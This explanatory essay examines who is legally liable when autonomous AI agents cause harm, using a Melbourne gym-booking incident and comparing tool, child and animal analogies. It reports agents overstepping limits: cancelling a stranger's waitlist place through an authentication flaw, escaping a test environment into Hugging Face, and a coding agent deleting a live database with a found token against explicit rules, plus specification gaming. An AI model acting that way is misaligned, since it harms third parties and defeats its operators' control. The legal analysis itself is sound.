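# Who Is Liable When an Autonomous AI Agent Causes Harm

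## How the law decides who pays for harm, and who stands behind an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions in other systems without a person approving each step. Most current agents run on large language models, and people use them to write software, manage email, make purchases and book appointments. Some agents have harmed strangers while pursuing their goals. Liability is legal responsibility for such harm, which usually means compensating the person who suffered it. Lawyers and legislators disagree about who should be liable when nobody told the agent to take the harmful step.

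A minor incident in Australia illustrates most of the difficulty. On 10 August 2026 the broadcaster ABC reported that a Melbourne man had asked an AI agent to get him into a popular pilates class. He was using OpenClaw, free agent software that runs on the user's own device, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. He had connected it to Anthropic's language model, Claude. The agent first found a way to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to the agent's reply, it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, and he was now third.

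The man told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it could not. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the interface through which other programs send commands to the gym's booking system checked users' identities when they made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but not when they cancelled. The agent could therefore remove a stranger but not put them back, and the stranger would have to rejoin at the end of the queue. The man then had the agent draft an email warning the software provider about the flaw, and he approved it.

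These are still allegations, based on the user's own account and the agent's messages as the ABC quoted them. A BBC report, reproduced in SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, dates the events to April and says the man has since deleted his blog post about them and declined an interview. The company behind the booking software told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond. Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published a notice the next day, but it relayed the ABC's report and offered no findings of its own (ASD, 2026). Nobody appears to have contacted the displaced gym-goer. Accounts also differ on what that person lost. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says the stranger was bumped from the class itself, while the fuller accounts describe a place on the waiting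 list.

The accounts also conflict on the order of events, which would matter much more in court. SigmaLive reports that the cancellation came after the man asked about the waiting list. The security researcher Florian Roth has argued that the user is to blame for the result because he asked to be moved to first place, which no legitimate feature of the system could do. But The Next Web, citing the ABC, reports that the first cancellation came before he made any such request. If that is right, his request cannot have caused it.

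### What a claimant has to show

If the displaced gym-goer wanted compensation, they would sue in a civil claim, where a court can order the defendant to pay. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes to punish the defendant, the standard of proof is higher, and most serious offences require a guilty state of mind. A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may face both over the same collision. Criminal law is hard to apply to AI agents. As Monash Lens' *The rise of the ‘machine defendant’* points out, a system's designer could argue that, whatever their state of mind, they did not commit the physical element of the offence because a machine performed the act.

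Civil claims divide further by whether the two sides had an agreement. A contract claim alleges a broken promise, and the contract itself often limits what the party at fault has to pay. The user presumably accepted Anthropic's terms, and the gym's members accepted the gym's. The displaced gym-goer had no agreement with the user, Anthropic or the people who built OpenClaw, so a claim against any of them would have to be in tort, the law of wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which a victim can claim compensation. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on AI agents and liability from the European think tank Interface, concentrates on tort because it is open to people who have no contract with whoever harmed them.

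The most common tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who reads a text message and runs into the car ahead is negligent. In common-law countries such as Australia, England and the United States, the claimant normally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the courts compensate.

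In the booking case, even the existence of a duty is uncertain. Every driver owes a duty to other road users, but it is much less obvious that someone who sends an agent to a website owes one to the site's other customers. Courts are also more cautious about recognising a duty when the harm is lost money or convenience than when it is physical injury. There is little precedent to help. At the start of 2026, the Australian law firm Mallesons wrote in *Agentic AI* that it knew of no Australian case about liability for what an AI agent had done.

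Breach means falling below the standard of a reasonable person in the defendant's position. Interface explains that courts set this standard by looking at industry practice, academic research, official guidance and existing legal requirements. A claimant could now cite ASD's notice, which advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review what the agents do. The burden of taking a precaution also matters, and some precautions take very little effort. Graham Barlow, a journalist at TechRadar, ends every prompt to an agent with an instruction to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. However, The Next Web cites Engadget's view that booking things is the standard demonstration AI companies use to sell agents, so a customer should hardly need to tell an agent not to hack anything when it makes a booking.

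For causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. In the booking case, several causes meet this test. The stranger would still be first in the queue if the user had not given the instructions, if Claude had not been trained as it was, if OpenClaw had not connected the model to the outside world, or if the gym's software had included the missing check. As Monash Lens notes, a defendant further removed from the harm can argue that the AI's unexpected conduct broke the chain of causation between the defendant's own conduct and the loss.

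The gym-goer would probably lose on the question of damage. Tort claims typically require material damage, as Interface notes, and even a lost opportunity to earn is hard to fit within that requirement. Losing a place in the queue for a pilates class is a much smaller harm. If the place had been worth real money, though, the case would be a fair test of who should pay, because very few other facts would complicate it.

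Foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have expected this kind of harm, is part of the first three elements. A gardener who leaves a hose across a public path can expect somebody to trip over it, but not a thief to siphon petrol with it. The claimant need only show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. In SigmaLive's account, when the user asked his agent about the waiting list, he already knew that it had got round one of the gym's limits. It was then not so hard to imagine that the agent would break the rules again, this time at another member's expense.

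The claimant also carries the burden of proof, which is hard to meet when even the developer cannot fully explain why a model took a particular step. Legislators and courts sometimes ease this burden in complex or high-risk cases. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can often infer fault from the circumstances alone, as when an autonomous car runs a red light. The cancellation of a stranger's reservation seems similar, but it is less clear whose fault a court would infer, because OpenClaw running Claude, unlike most cars, has no single obvious manufacturer.

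Under other rules, the victim does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. Strict liability makes a defendant pay however careful it was. In many American states, a demolition firm whose explosives crack a neighbour's wall must pay for the damage even if it followed every precaution. Interface says that strict liability usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities like this one, and that it can also suit cases where the responsible party is obvious but a breach of duty would be too hard for the victim to prove. Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another committed. If a bakery's driver runs a red light on a delivery round and hits a parked car, the bakery pays, although its owner did nothing wrong. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm caused by a defective product, such as a kettle with a badly insulated handle.

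### Developer, deployer, user and third party

A claim under these rules requires a defendant. An AI agent usually has several people or companies behind it, and they differ mainly in what each controls.

| Role | Who this is | What they control | In the booking case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trains the model or builds the agent | Training, built-in limits, the software that connects the model to other systems | Anthropic for Claude; the OpenClaw project for the agent software |
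| Deployer | The business that puts the agent to work | Permissions: which accounts, data and systems the agent can reach | The user himself |
| User | The person who gives the agent a particular task | The task, its wording, and any approval of steps along the way | The Melbourne man |
| Third party | Someone harmed who has no contract with the other three | Nothing | The displaced gym-goer |

The booking case doesn't fit this scheme neatly. No business stood between the software and the customer. The man set OpenClaw up himself and had earlier used it for his email and calendar, so he was both deployer and user. The developer's role is split between the maker of OpenClaw and the maker of the model it runs on. Anthropic did not make OpenClaw, which works with whichever model its user chooses, and according to The Next Web, Anthropic had cut its Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in April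 over the cost of running it. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer at the firm Thomsons, told the ABC that the operator of the vulnerable booking system was also a possible defendant.

Commercial chains are longer. Axios adds the cloud provider that hosts a model. Interface breaks the developer's work into stages that different companies may carry out, such as collecting data, training the model, adjusting it for a purpose and designing the interface. Lawyers call the result the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute that the victim struggles to prove that any one contribution led to the harm. Interface argues that deployers often bear an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power in contract negotiations than the companies above them in the chain.

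It is also hard for users and third parties to see who controls an agent. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes how a developer can use instructions and connections that the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour shops that share revenue with the developer. Third parties see even less than users. People do not always know that they are dealing with an AI agent, and someone who does not know that an agent caused the harm has no reason to look for its developer or deployer. As far as anyone has reported, the gym-goer in Melbourne has never learned why the place disappeared.

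### What an agent adds to ordinary software

Programs have caused harm for decades without much doubt about where to look for the cause. The Melbourne man could have used a simple script to submit the gym's booking form the moment a class opened. If that script had cancelled somebody's reservation, a programmer would have written the command to cancel, on purpose or by mistake, and a court could examine that decision. Mallesons distinguishes workflows, in which a language model and other tools follow steps that somebody fixed beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and uses the result of each to decide what to try next. According to the published accounts, the agent itself chose the command that removed the stranger as a means to its goal, and nobody wrote or requested that command.

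Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) finds the same division of labour across dozens of recent breaches, with people setting the objective and agents improvising the means. In one of them, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. ASD calls one version of this improvisation "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Improvisation is a problem for negligence law because taking care usually means anticipating particular steps and guarding against them. Interface asks whether, when an agent misreads an instruction, the user should have worded it better or the developer should have built a system that copes with vague wording. Both answers are reasonable, but they would make different parties liable.

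The AI agent itself cannot be made to pay. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* states that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that in most legal systems only a legal person, meaning a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises, can owe duties, be sued or pay damages. Some scholars have proposed making AI agents legal persons, but no legislature has done so. The word "agent" misleads here because in law it means a person with authority to act for another, the principal, who generally answers for what the agent does within that authority. Mallesons points out that AI agents are IT systems, not agents in this legal sense.

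Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) ask in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* whether the developer, the deployer or the user can escape liability by arguing that the machine acted by itself. If all of them could, the victim would receive no compensation.

Lawyers differ on how far existing law rules this out. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, published a statement in July 2026 on AI harms that nobody caused deliberately. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), it concluded that victims in England and Wales have remedies through contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation, without any special AI statute. The statement does not bind courts, though Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart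 contracts. Delaney was far less sure about Australian law, under which he called liability for such conduct an "unknown area". He thought the booking case would depend on what the user had authorised, which risks anyone could reasonably have anticipated, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. The Taskforce is right that courts have plenty of rules to choose from, but courts still have to decide which of them fits a system that picks its own methods and cannot itself be a defendant. Judges usually deal with something new by asking what it most resembles, and each comparison leads to a different rule about who pays. If the agent in Melbourne was a tool, the natural defendant is the man who used it, but if it was a defective product, the claim is against Anthropic or whoever built OpenClaw.

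## The agent as a tool of its owner or user

Under the tool analogy, whatever an AI agent does counts as an act of the person or company using it, just as a carpenter who drills through a water pipe is responsible for the damage. American lawyers thought of computer programs this way long before companies sold AI agents. The main support for this view comes from two texts from around 2000.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published the Restatement (Third) of Agency in 2006 to summarise the case law on legal agents. Courts often follow it, although it does not bind them. Under comment e to section 1.04, only a legal person can be a principal or a legal agent, which excludes animals and inanimate objects. The comment describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Powell's note *Autonomous Systems as Legal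 Agents*, which argues for making autonomous systems persons in agency law, points out that the drafters qualified this description with the words "at present".

In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was the Restatement's lead drafter, classed programs that enter into transactions by themselves with typewriters, calculators and fax machines. If one malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, agency law treats the user like anyone else whose equipment has malfunctioned. An employer may avoid liability if an employee was on a "frolic", such as a delivery driver who hits a cyclist after driving forty miles off the route to see a friend. DeMott argued that a malfunctioning program is nothing like that driver, so its user cannot rely on this defense.

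The second text is the official comment to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that 49 states have adopted. The Act covers "electronic agents", which are programs that a person uses to start or answer a transaction without an individual reviewing it. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) quotes the comment at length. According to the comment, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally "responsible for the results obtained by the use of that tool" because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". These drafters also hedged, saying that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and devising new instructions for themselves, and that courts could then read the definition accordingly.

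The Restatement treats programs as instruments because they have no legal capacity, while the comment to the Act does so because they have no will. A more capable program weakens the second reason, but the first holds until a legislature or a court makes software a legal person. Powell points out that the Restatement's notes credit animals with purposes, desires and aversions, yet the Restatement still classes animals as instrumentalities. In one of its illustrations, a dog has learned to fetch beer from the local shop on account, and the owner has to pay for the beer.

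Most of the court decisions behind the analogy also concern purchases. Seng and Tan start with an American case from 1933, in which the court held that a coin-operated gas meter had made a sale without human involvement. An English court treated a ticket machine at the entrance to a car park as making the contract for the garage. In Singapore, a shop's website automatically accepted orders for laser printers at a mistaken low price. The court held that this formed contracts but set them aside because of the mistake. The country's Court of Appeal later held that a cryptocurrency trade between two companies' software also formed a contract, and let it stand although the exchange rate was an obvious error. None of these judges needed to attribute intentions to the machine, because they treated its deals as the contracts of whoever had set it up to deal with the public or the market.

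Seng and Tan give the fullest defence of extending this reasoning to AI. They argue that surprising behaviour is not evidence of independence. When the Go-playing program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators took one of its moves for a blunder and later called it brilliant, but people had written the program and defined what counted as success. They also think that making software a legal agent would create more problems than it solved. A human agent who exceeds their authority can owe the other side damages, but a program cannot make an enforceable promise. If the owner paid in its place, the owner would in effect be both principal and agent.

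Part of this defence is out of date. Seng and Tan relied on the limits of 2021 software, which they said could not handle an arbitrarily wide range of tasks, including novel ones. A single agent can now write software, manage an inbox and use an unfamiliar booking system, so a defence of the analogy today should not rest on the software's limits. Their other point, that software cannot be a legal agent until the law makes it a person, is unaffected. There is also a practical reason to treat agents as tools. If a company could avoid liability by blaming its agents, it could reduce its liability by supervising them less.

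### Ferguson and the FTC

The most prominent recent supporter of the analogy is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against unfair and deceptive business practices. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" while he was chairman. Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had said a system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. His argument depends on that factual claim, so it covers only tools that do what they are told, and everyone agrees about those. DeMott's version also covers tools that do something else.

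In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan calls the speech the Trump administration's clearest message yet on liability for autonomous agents. Ferguson did not want new laws and thought the FTC should first use its existing powers. Within days, news outlets reported that the agency had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for safety. The investigation reportedly concerns safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, the agency planned to seek testimony from executives as part of an industry-wide inquiry. But an investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law, and, as Brinsa points out, no rule, statute or court decision backs the chairman's remarks.

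Two years earlier to the day, Ferguson had used similar reasoning to argue that an AI company should not be liable. The FTC had brought a case against Rytr because customers could use its AI writing service to generate fake consumer reviews, and it settled the case in 2024. Ferguson, then a commissioner but not yet chair, dissented. As Zweifel-Keegan summarises the dissent, the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid, and the FTC exceeded that power by punishing the maker of a general-purpose tool because other people might use it to deceive. Brinsa explains that, in Ferguson's view, a company whose product has both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a particular customer was planning something illegal. In December 2025, by which time Ferguson was chair, the agency cancelled its order against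 Rytr.

In the same dissent, he supported the agency's case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do, because the company itself had made the deceptive claims.

The two positions are consistent. Both times Ferguson looked to the human who had directed the software, which in Rytr's case was the customer who wanted a fake review. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had both built the agents and was running them, so the tool analogy fits easily. The analogy helps much less when one company trains the model, someone else builds the agent and a third person sets it a harmless task. Press accounts of the Austin speech already differ on this. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, reports that accountability lies with the "human operators", while Zweifel-Keegan tells businesses that they are responsible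 for their own agents. Neither description clearly covers a developer whose customer was directing the agent.

### A chatbot's promise and California's statute

The case that lawyers cite most often for the analogy involved a chatbot rather than an agent. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But under the policy on another page of the site, which the chatbot's answer linked to, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it.

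He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. According to the American law firm FKKS, the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and rejected the idea. It held that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

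The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. Lee and colleagues point out that it does not bind American courts and that it concerned an ordinary dispute about misleading a consumer. Moffatt won the claim for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, not simply because the chatbot belonged to the airline. The tool analogy was a reason to reject the airline's excuse, but liability depended on the finding of carelessness.

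California has since put the first half of that reasoning into law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI alleged to have caused harm from arguing in defence that the AI caused it autonomously. Lee and colleagues call the statute narrow. It does not create strict liability, and it leaves every other defence in place and lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

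If a florist's AI agent, looking for an earlier delivery slot, cancels another shop's order at the wholesaler, California's AB 316 bars the florist from arguing in defence that the agent acted on its own. The florist can still argue that nobody could have expected a purchasing agent to be able to change other customers' orders, that its settings were the ones any sensible shop would use, and that the wholesaler should have secured its system. If the other shop sues for negligence, it still has to prove that the florist was careless. AB 316 applies to the developer too, but the developer can make the same kinds of argument as the florist, so the other shop may recover nothing from either.

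### Which human pays, and by what standard

The analogy therefore firmly establishes that the machine is not to blame. Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, reach the same conclusion without relying on the idea of a tool. According to Lee and colleagues, Gervais and Nay separate status (whether something is a legal person) from attribution (how the law assigns conduct and intent to somebody). Attribution can work without status. In their words, the AI is "the means of attribution, not its target". This leaves open who the target is and what a claimant has to prove against them.

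The standard depends heavily on whether the complaint is about a deal or about damage. If the florist's agent orders 500 roses when the shop needed 50, the wholesaler can normally hold the florist to the order. The florist's care in setting up the agent makes no difference, because the florist put it there to place orders and the wholesaler relied on what it received. The law protects people who take a communication at face value, and usually someone has to be held to it. The shop that lost its delivery slot never dealt with the florist, and there is no statement or promise to attribute to anyone. Calling the agent a tool identifies whose equipment did the damage, but it doesn't settle whether the owner must pay for damage they neither wanted nor carelessly allowed.

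The comment to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which assigns responsibility for "results", seems to make the owner liable. But the Act is about transactions, and even defenders of the tool analogy do not read it so broadly. In tort, Seng and Tan write, liability depends on negligence. The user is liable for failing to take care in "selecting, testing, operating and monitoring" the agent, not for the agent's failure itself. They accept that negligence can be difficult and expensive to prove, since the error might be in the code, the training data, the design or the safeguards. They would therefore make defendants hand over records of how the system worked and, where the facts speak for themselves, expect whoever controls the evidence to produce it. These measures would help a claimant prove carelessness, but they would not help if the defendant had been careful.

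Seng and Tan also show how the analogy can lead to different defendants for different errors, in an argument with Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who favour treating software as a legal agent. If the user of an eBay bidding agent types in the wrong maximum price, or the agent follows its rules into a purchase the user would have refused, Seng and Tan would generally leave the loss with the user. If the software malfunctions, they would have eBay pay because it built and runs the system. This works well for an auction bot, because anyone can compare its rules with what it did, but it is much harder to apply to an agent running on a language model. If such an agent reads "get me an earlier slot" as permission to cancel someone else's, a court could about equally plausibly call that a badly worded request or a defect in the model, and who bears the loss would depend on which it chose.

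FKKS suggest another way to choose, by asking which human or company was in the best position to prevent the harm. The question is sensible, but it concerns control and cost, and calling the agent a tool does not answer it.

Calling something a tool also doesn't settle how strict the liability rule should be. The Rytr dissent would clear a toolmaker unless it had reason to know of the customer's unlawful plans. Florida's rule for cars is much stricter. In 1920 the state's Supreme Court held in *Southern Cotton Oil v. Anderson* that a car is a dangerous instrumentality, so an owner who willingly lets someone else drive it must pay for harm that the driver negligently causes. This applies even if the owner checked the driver's licence and had the brakes serviced. Florida's legislature has since capped the liability of private owners who lend their cars, and in 2005 Congress exempted rental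 companies that were not themselves at fault. Those exceptions are choices about who should bear the cost of road accidents, and they don't depend on whether a car is an instrument.

For the displaced gym-goer in Melbourne, the Rytr test would probably rule out a claim against Anthropic, while a rule modeled on Florida's would point to the man who set up the agent and let it use the booking system. But Florida's rule is hard to apply to AI agents. It holds the owner liable even if he was not at fault, but it still requires a negligent driver, and an AI agent has no human driver. A court would have to either ask whether the software itself acted carelessly, which treats it more like an employee than a car, or drop the requirement of carelessness.

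### A tool that picks its own methods

A carpenter decides where to drill a hole, and the drill makes it there. If the hole is in the wrong place, the carpenter's use of the drill is a good reason to hold the carpenter liable. This reasoning doesn't carry over to an AI agent, because the user chooses only the result. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, describe such a system as having agency over the means but not the ends. In their example, the user of a research agent picks the question and decides what to do with the report, while the software decides which sources to trust and how to weigh them when they conflict. The software therefore makes choices that a calculator doesn't, but it has no goals of its own.

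The word "use" explains less when the user gives the agent a loosely defined goal. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform or is bound by limits that the user never stated. If the agent makes the money by flooding a competitor's page with false complaints, the user certainly used it to make money. But the competitor would sue for defamation, and it is much less natural to say that the user used the agent to defame a competitor.

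*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains the technical side with a game of chess. A program that can perceive only the board and knows only the legal moves will try to win by playing chess. One that can reason broadly and act beyond the board might distract its opponent, make an illegal move while nobody is looking or take extra computing power. These would all be specification gaming, because they serve the goal but not the programmer's wishes. The program would still be competently pursuing its objective, so it would not have malfunctioned the way a jammed fax machine has. DeMott's rule that users answer for malfunctions as they would with any other equipment was written for a simpler kind of failure.

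In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), David Vladeck predicted that the first fully autonomous machines, perhaps driverless cars and drone aircraft, "will not be tools". Powell distinguishes automated systems, which carry out complex functions in structured surroundings, from autonomous ones, which can cope with events that nobody planned for. On this reading, the Restatement's drafters were thinking only of automated systems when they wrote "at present", and that period has ended.

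Defenders of the analogy can fairly reply that people built the agent's autonomy and other people permitted it. An agent has only the access people give it. As Brinsa puts it, someone selected the model, wrote or approved its instructions, connected it to other systems, issued its credentials and decided which actions would need approval. Desai and Riedl, who regard AI agents as "fundamentally software", add that an agent mostly acts on the world by sending requests to other companies' computers through interfaces that those companies design. These interfaces determine which requests succeed.

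An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, shows how much the reply explains. In April 2026, a coding agent there ran into a problem with its credentials. Brinsa reports that it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume holding the company's live database, along with the backups, in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, so it was not a tool doing what it was told. But it never exceeded its access. Somebody had left a token that could delete live data where the agent could find it, and the cloud provider's system did not require a second confirmation.

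That is a persuasive account of where the danger came from, and it shows that there are still human decisions to examine when an agent is autonomous. But it changes the accusation, because the carpenter is responsible for what they did with the drill, while PocketOS and its suppliers can be criticized for what they made possible, each through a separate decision that may have been defensible. Brinsa gives the example of an agent that leaks a customer's private data while answering a complaint, although neither the user, the deployer, nor the developer used it to do so. The user wanted only a draft, the deployer had connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer had built it to send messages without asking.

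If one of those decisions was careless, ordinary negligence law can handle the case, and the tool analogy helps by keeping the machine's supposed independence out of the argument. If all of them were reasonable, the analogy supports liability only with an added rule that people must answer for what they set loose even when they were careful. The law's models for that kind of responsibility come from things that move on their own, such as animals, rather than from tools such as drills.

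## The agent as a child or an animal in someone's care

Some writers think children and animals are a better model for autonomous machines than tools are, because both also act without instructions and the law already makes someone answer for them. A dog left in a yard may dig under the fence, and a ten-year-old left alone may throw stones at passing cars. Agency law treats animals as instruments, including a dog that fetches beer on its owner's account, but tort law has separate rules for the harm that animals and children do.

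*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) compares harm that a machine causes without anyone's carelessness to a natural event, for which the victim has no claim in tort. The rules that make people pay for harm done by a child or animal in their care could fill that gap if applied to machines, though they vary a great deal in how often they require payment.

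### What parents owe

In common-law countries, a victim who wants parents to pay for a child's wrong must prove that the parents failed to take reasonable care in supervising the child. In the Australian case *Smith v Leurs* (1945), a thirteen-year-old hit another boy in the eye with a stone from a slingshot. His parents knew he had the slingshot and had forbidden him to use it away from home. The High Court held that this was reasonable care, so they owed nothing. American law is similar. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) states that parents are liable only if they knew the child had a propensity to cause a specific type of harm and failed to act.

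Most American states also have statutes that make parents pay for some of their children's deliberate acts without proof of poor supervision, usually up to a low limit. In New York, parents owe at most $5,000 if a child between ten and eighteen wilfully damages someone's property.

Section 832 of the German Civil Code reverses the burden of proof. Anyone with a legal duty to supervise a minor must pay for harm that the minor unlawfully causes, unless they can show that they supervised properly or that the harm would have happened anyway. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed a claim by record companies against the parents of a thirteen-year-old who had shared music files online after they told him not to. The court held that parents of a child who generally follows the rules need not monitor his internet use until they have concrete signs that he is breaking them.

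French parents used to have a similar defence, but the country's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, abolished it in the *Bertrand* ruling of February 1997. A twelve-year-old on a bicycle had collided with a motorcycle. The court held that the boy's father was liable however well he had supervised his son, unless the victim was at fault or the cause was force majeure, an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. In 2001 the court added that parents can be liable even if the child did nothing wrong.

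### What keepers of animals owe

At common law, someone who keeps a wild animal, such as a tiger or an elephant, is strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes the species dangerous, even if the cage was strong and the animal had always been gentle. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only after learning, or having reason to know, that the animal has a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. Lawyers call this the "one free bite" rule, although a dog that regularly lunges at visitors may give its owner enough warning without biting anyone. Many American states have dropped the rule for dogs. In California, for example, the owner is generally liable even for a dog's first bite.

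The rule is harder to apply when an animal's behaviour is normal for its species only in particular circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), horses took fright at something unknown, broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. Their keepers had fenced the field with reasonable care, but the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held them strictly liable by three votes to two. Horses do not usually charge through fences, but keepers know that they may do so in a panic.

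Under section 833 of the German Civil Code, a pet's keeper is liable for harm the pet causes, regardless of fault, but someone who keeps a domestic animal for a business or a livelihood can avoid liability by proving reasonable care. In France, the owner, or whoever was using the animal at the time, is liable without proof of fault.

### From dogs to machines

Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher at the University of Turin, discusses these comparisons in *The Laws of Robots* (2013), partly through the Italian Civil Code. To avoid liability under that code, parents must prove they could not have prevented their child's act, and an animal's keeper must prove that an unforeseeable outside event caused the harm. Pagallo has argued that some acts of robots should count as a new source of responsibility for the behaviour of others, a category that traditionally covers children, animals and employees.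 He has also looked to Roman slave law for a way to limit a robot owner's liability.

"Robots as Animals" (Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu, 2009) proposed animal law as a framework for liability, and "Liability in Robotics" (Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues, 2010) developed the idea. As Lior describes it, the second paper compares owning a robot with owning a dog, treats robots as more predictable than wild animals, and ranks how dangerous they are by the human needs they were built to meet. Sophia Duffy and Jamie Patrick Hopkins applied the law on dogs to driverless cars in 2013. In *The New Breed*, Kate Darling, a specialist in robot ethics, proposed animals as a general model for robots. According to *Robotics Through Science Fiction* (2022), the comparison with animals is attractive because lawyers can use existing frameworks without first settling how autonomous a machine is.

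Another advantage of animal law is that a dog, unlike a child, is property rather than a legal person, so a court can treat software like a dog without giving it any legal standing. But most of these works are about robots with a single body and an identifiable owner, and those assumptions are much less likely to hold for an agent such as the one in Melbourne.

### The gym booking under each rule

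The displaced gym-goer's chances of compensation would be quite different under each rule. This comparison assumes that the lost place was worth money, that a court would compensate a purely financial loss, and that the man who set up the agent counts as its parent or keeper. The second assumption is generous, since the American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, for example, limits strict liability for animals to physical harm.

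| If the court treats the agent as | What would decide the claim | Would the user pay? |
|---|---|---|
| A child, at common law | Whether the stranger can prove careless supervision | Possibly |
| A child, in Germany | Whether the user can prove proper supervision | Probably |
| A child, in France | Whether force majeure or the stranger's own fault caused the loss | Yes |
| A wild animal, at common law | Whether the harm was typical of such agents | Probably |
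| A domestic animal, at common law | Whether the user knew of the tendency | Arguable |
| A pet, in Germany | Whether the agent caused the loss | Yes |

The common-law claims depend largely on what the man already knew. By the time he asked about the waiting list, he had seen the agent get round one of the gym's limits, but that may not have been the right kind of warning. Under the American rule, the harm must come from the tendency that the keeper knew about, and knowing that a dog steals food is different from knowing that it bites. The agent broke the gym's rules when it booked months ahead, but it didn't remove anyone, whereas the cancellation was aimed at another member.

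The stranger still has the better argument. Both times, the agent used a flaw in the booking system to get something the gym did not allow. The man had also asked to move up a queue, which he could do only if somebody else lost their place. According to ACS's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent reported that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". A parent in *Smith v Leurs* could point to a rule set in advance, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the man had told the agent to leave other members' bookings alone. If he hadn't, that would hurt him even more in Germany, where he would have to prove that he had supervised the agent properly.

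If the agent had removed the stranger on its first task, the stranger would probably lose under the common-law rules on both parents and domestic animals. Under the French rule on parents, the man would still pay. The distinction between wild and domestic animals can decide a case about a first incident, and many disputes about agents will concern something the user had never seen an agent do. Lior argues that the distinction adds little for AI because both categories will most likely lead to strict liability, but this is true only once the keeper knows about the danger.

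Applied to software, the German rule on animals would oddly be more lenient to companies than to private users, even though companies can usually insure against the loss more easily. The man in Melbourne used his agent for private convenience, so he would have to pay, like a pet owner, even if he had been careful. A florist whose purchasing agent cancelled another shop's order could escape liability by proving reasonable care, because the agent served a business. That exception protects people such as farmers, whose living depends on their animals.

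### Where the comparison breaks down

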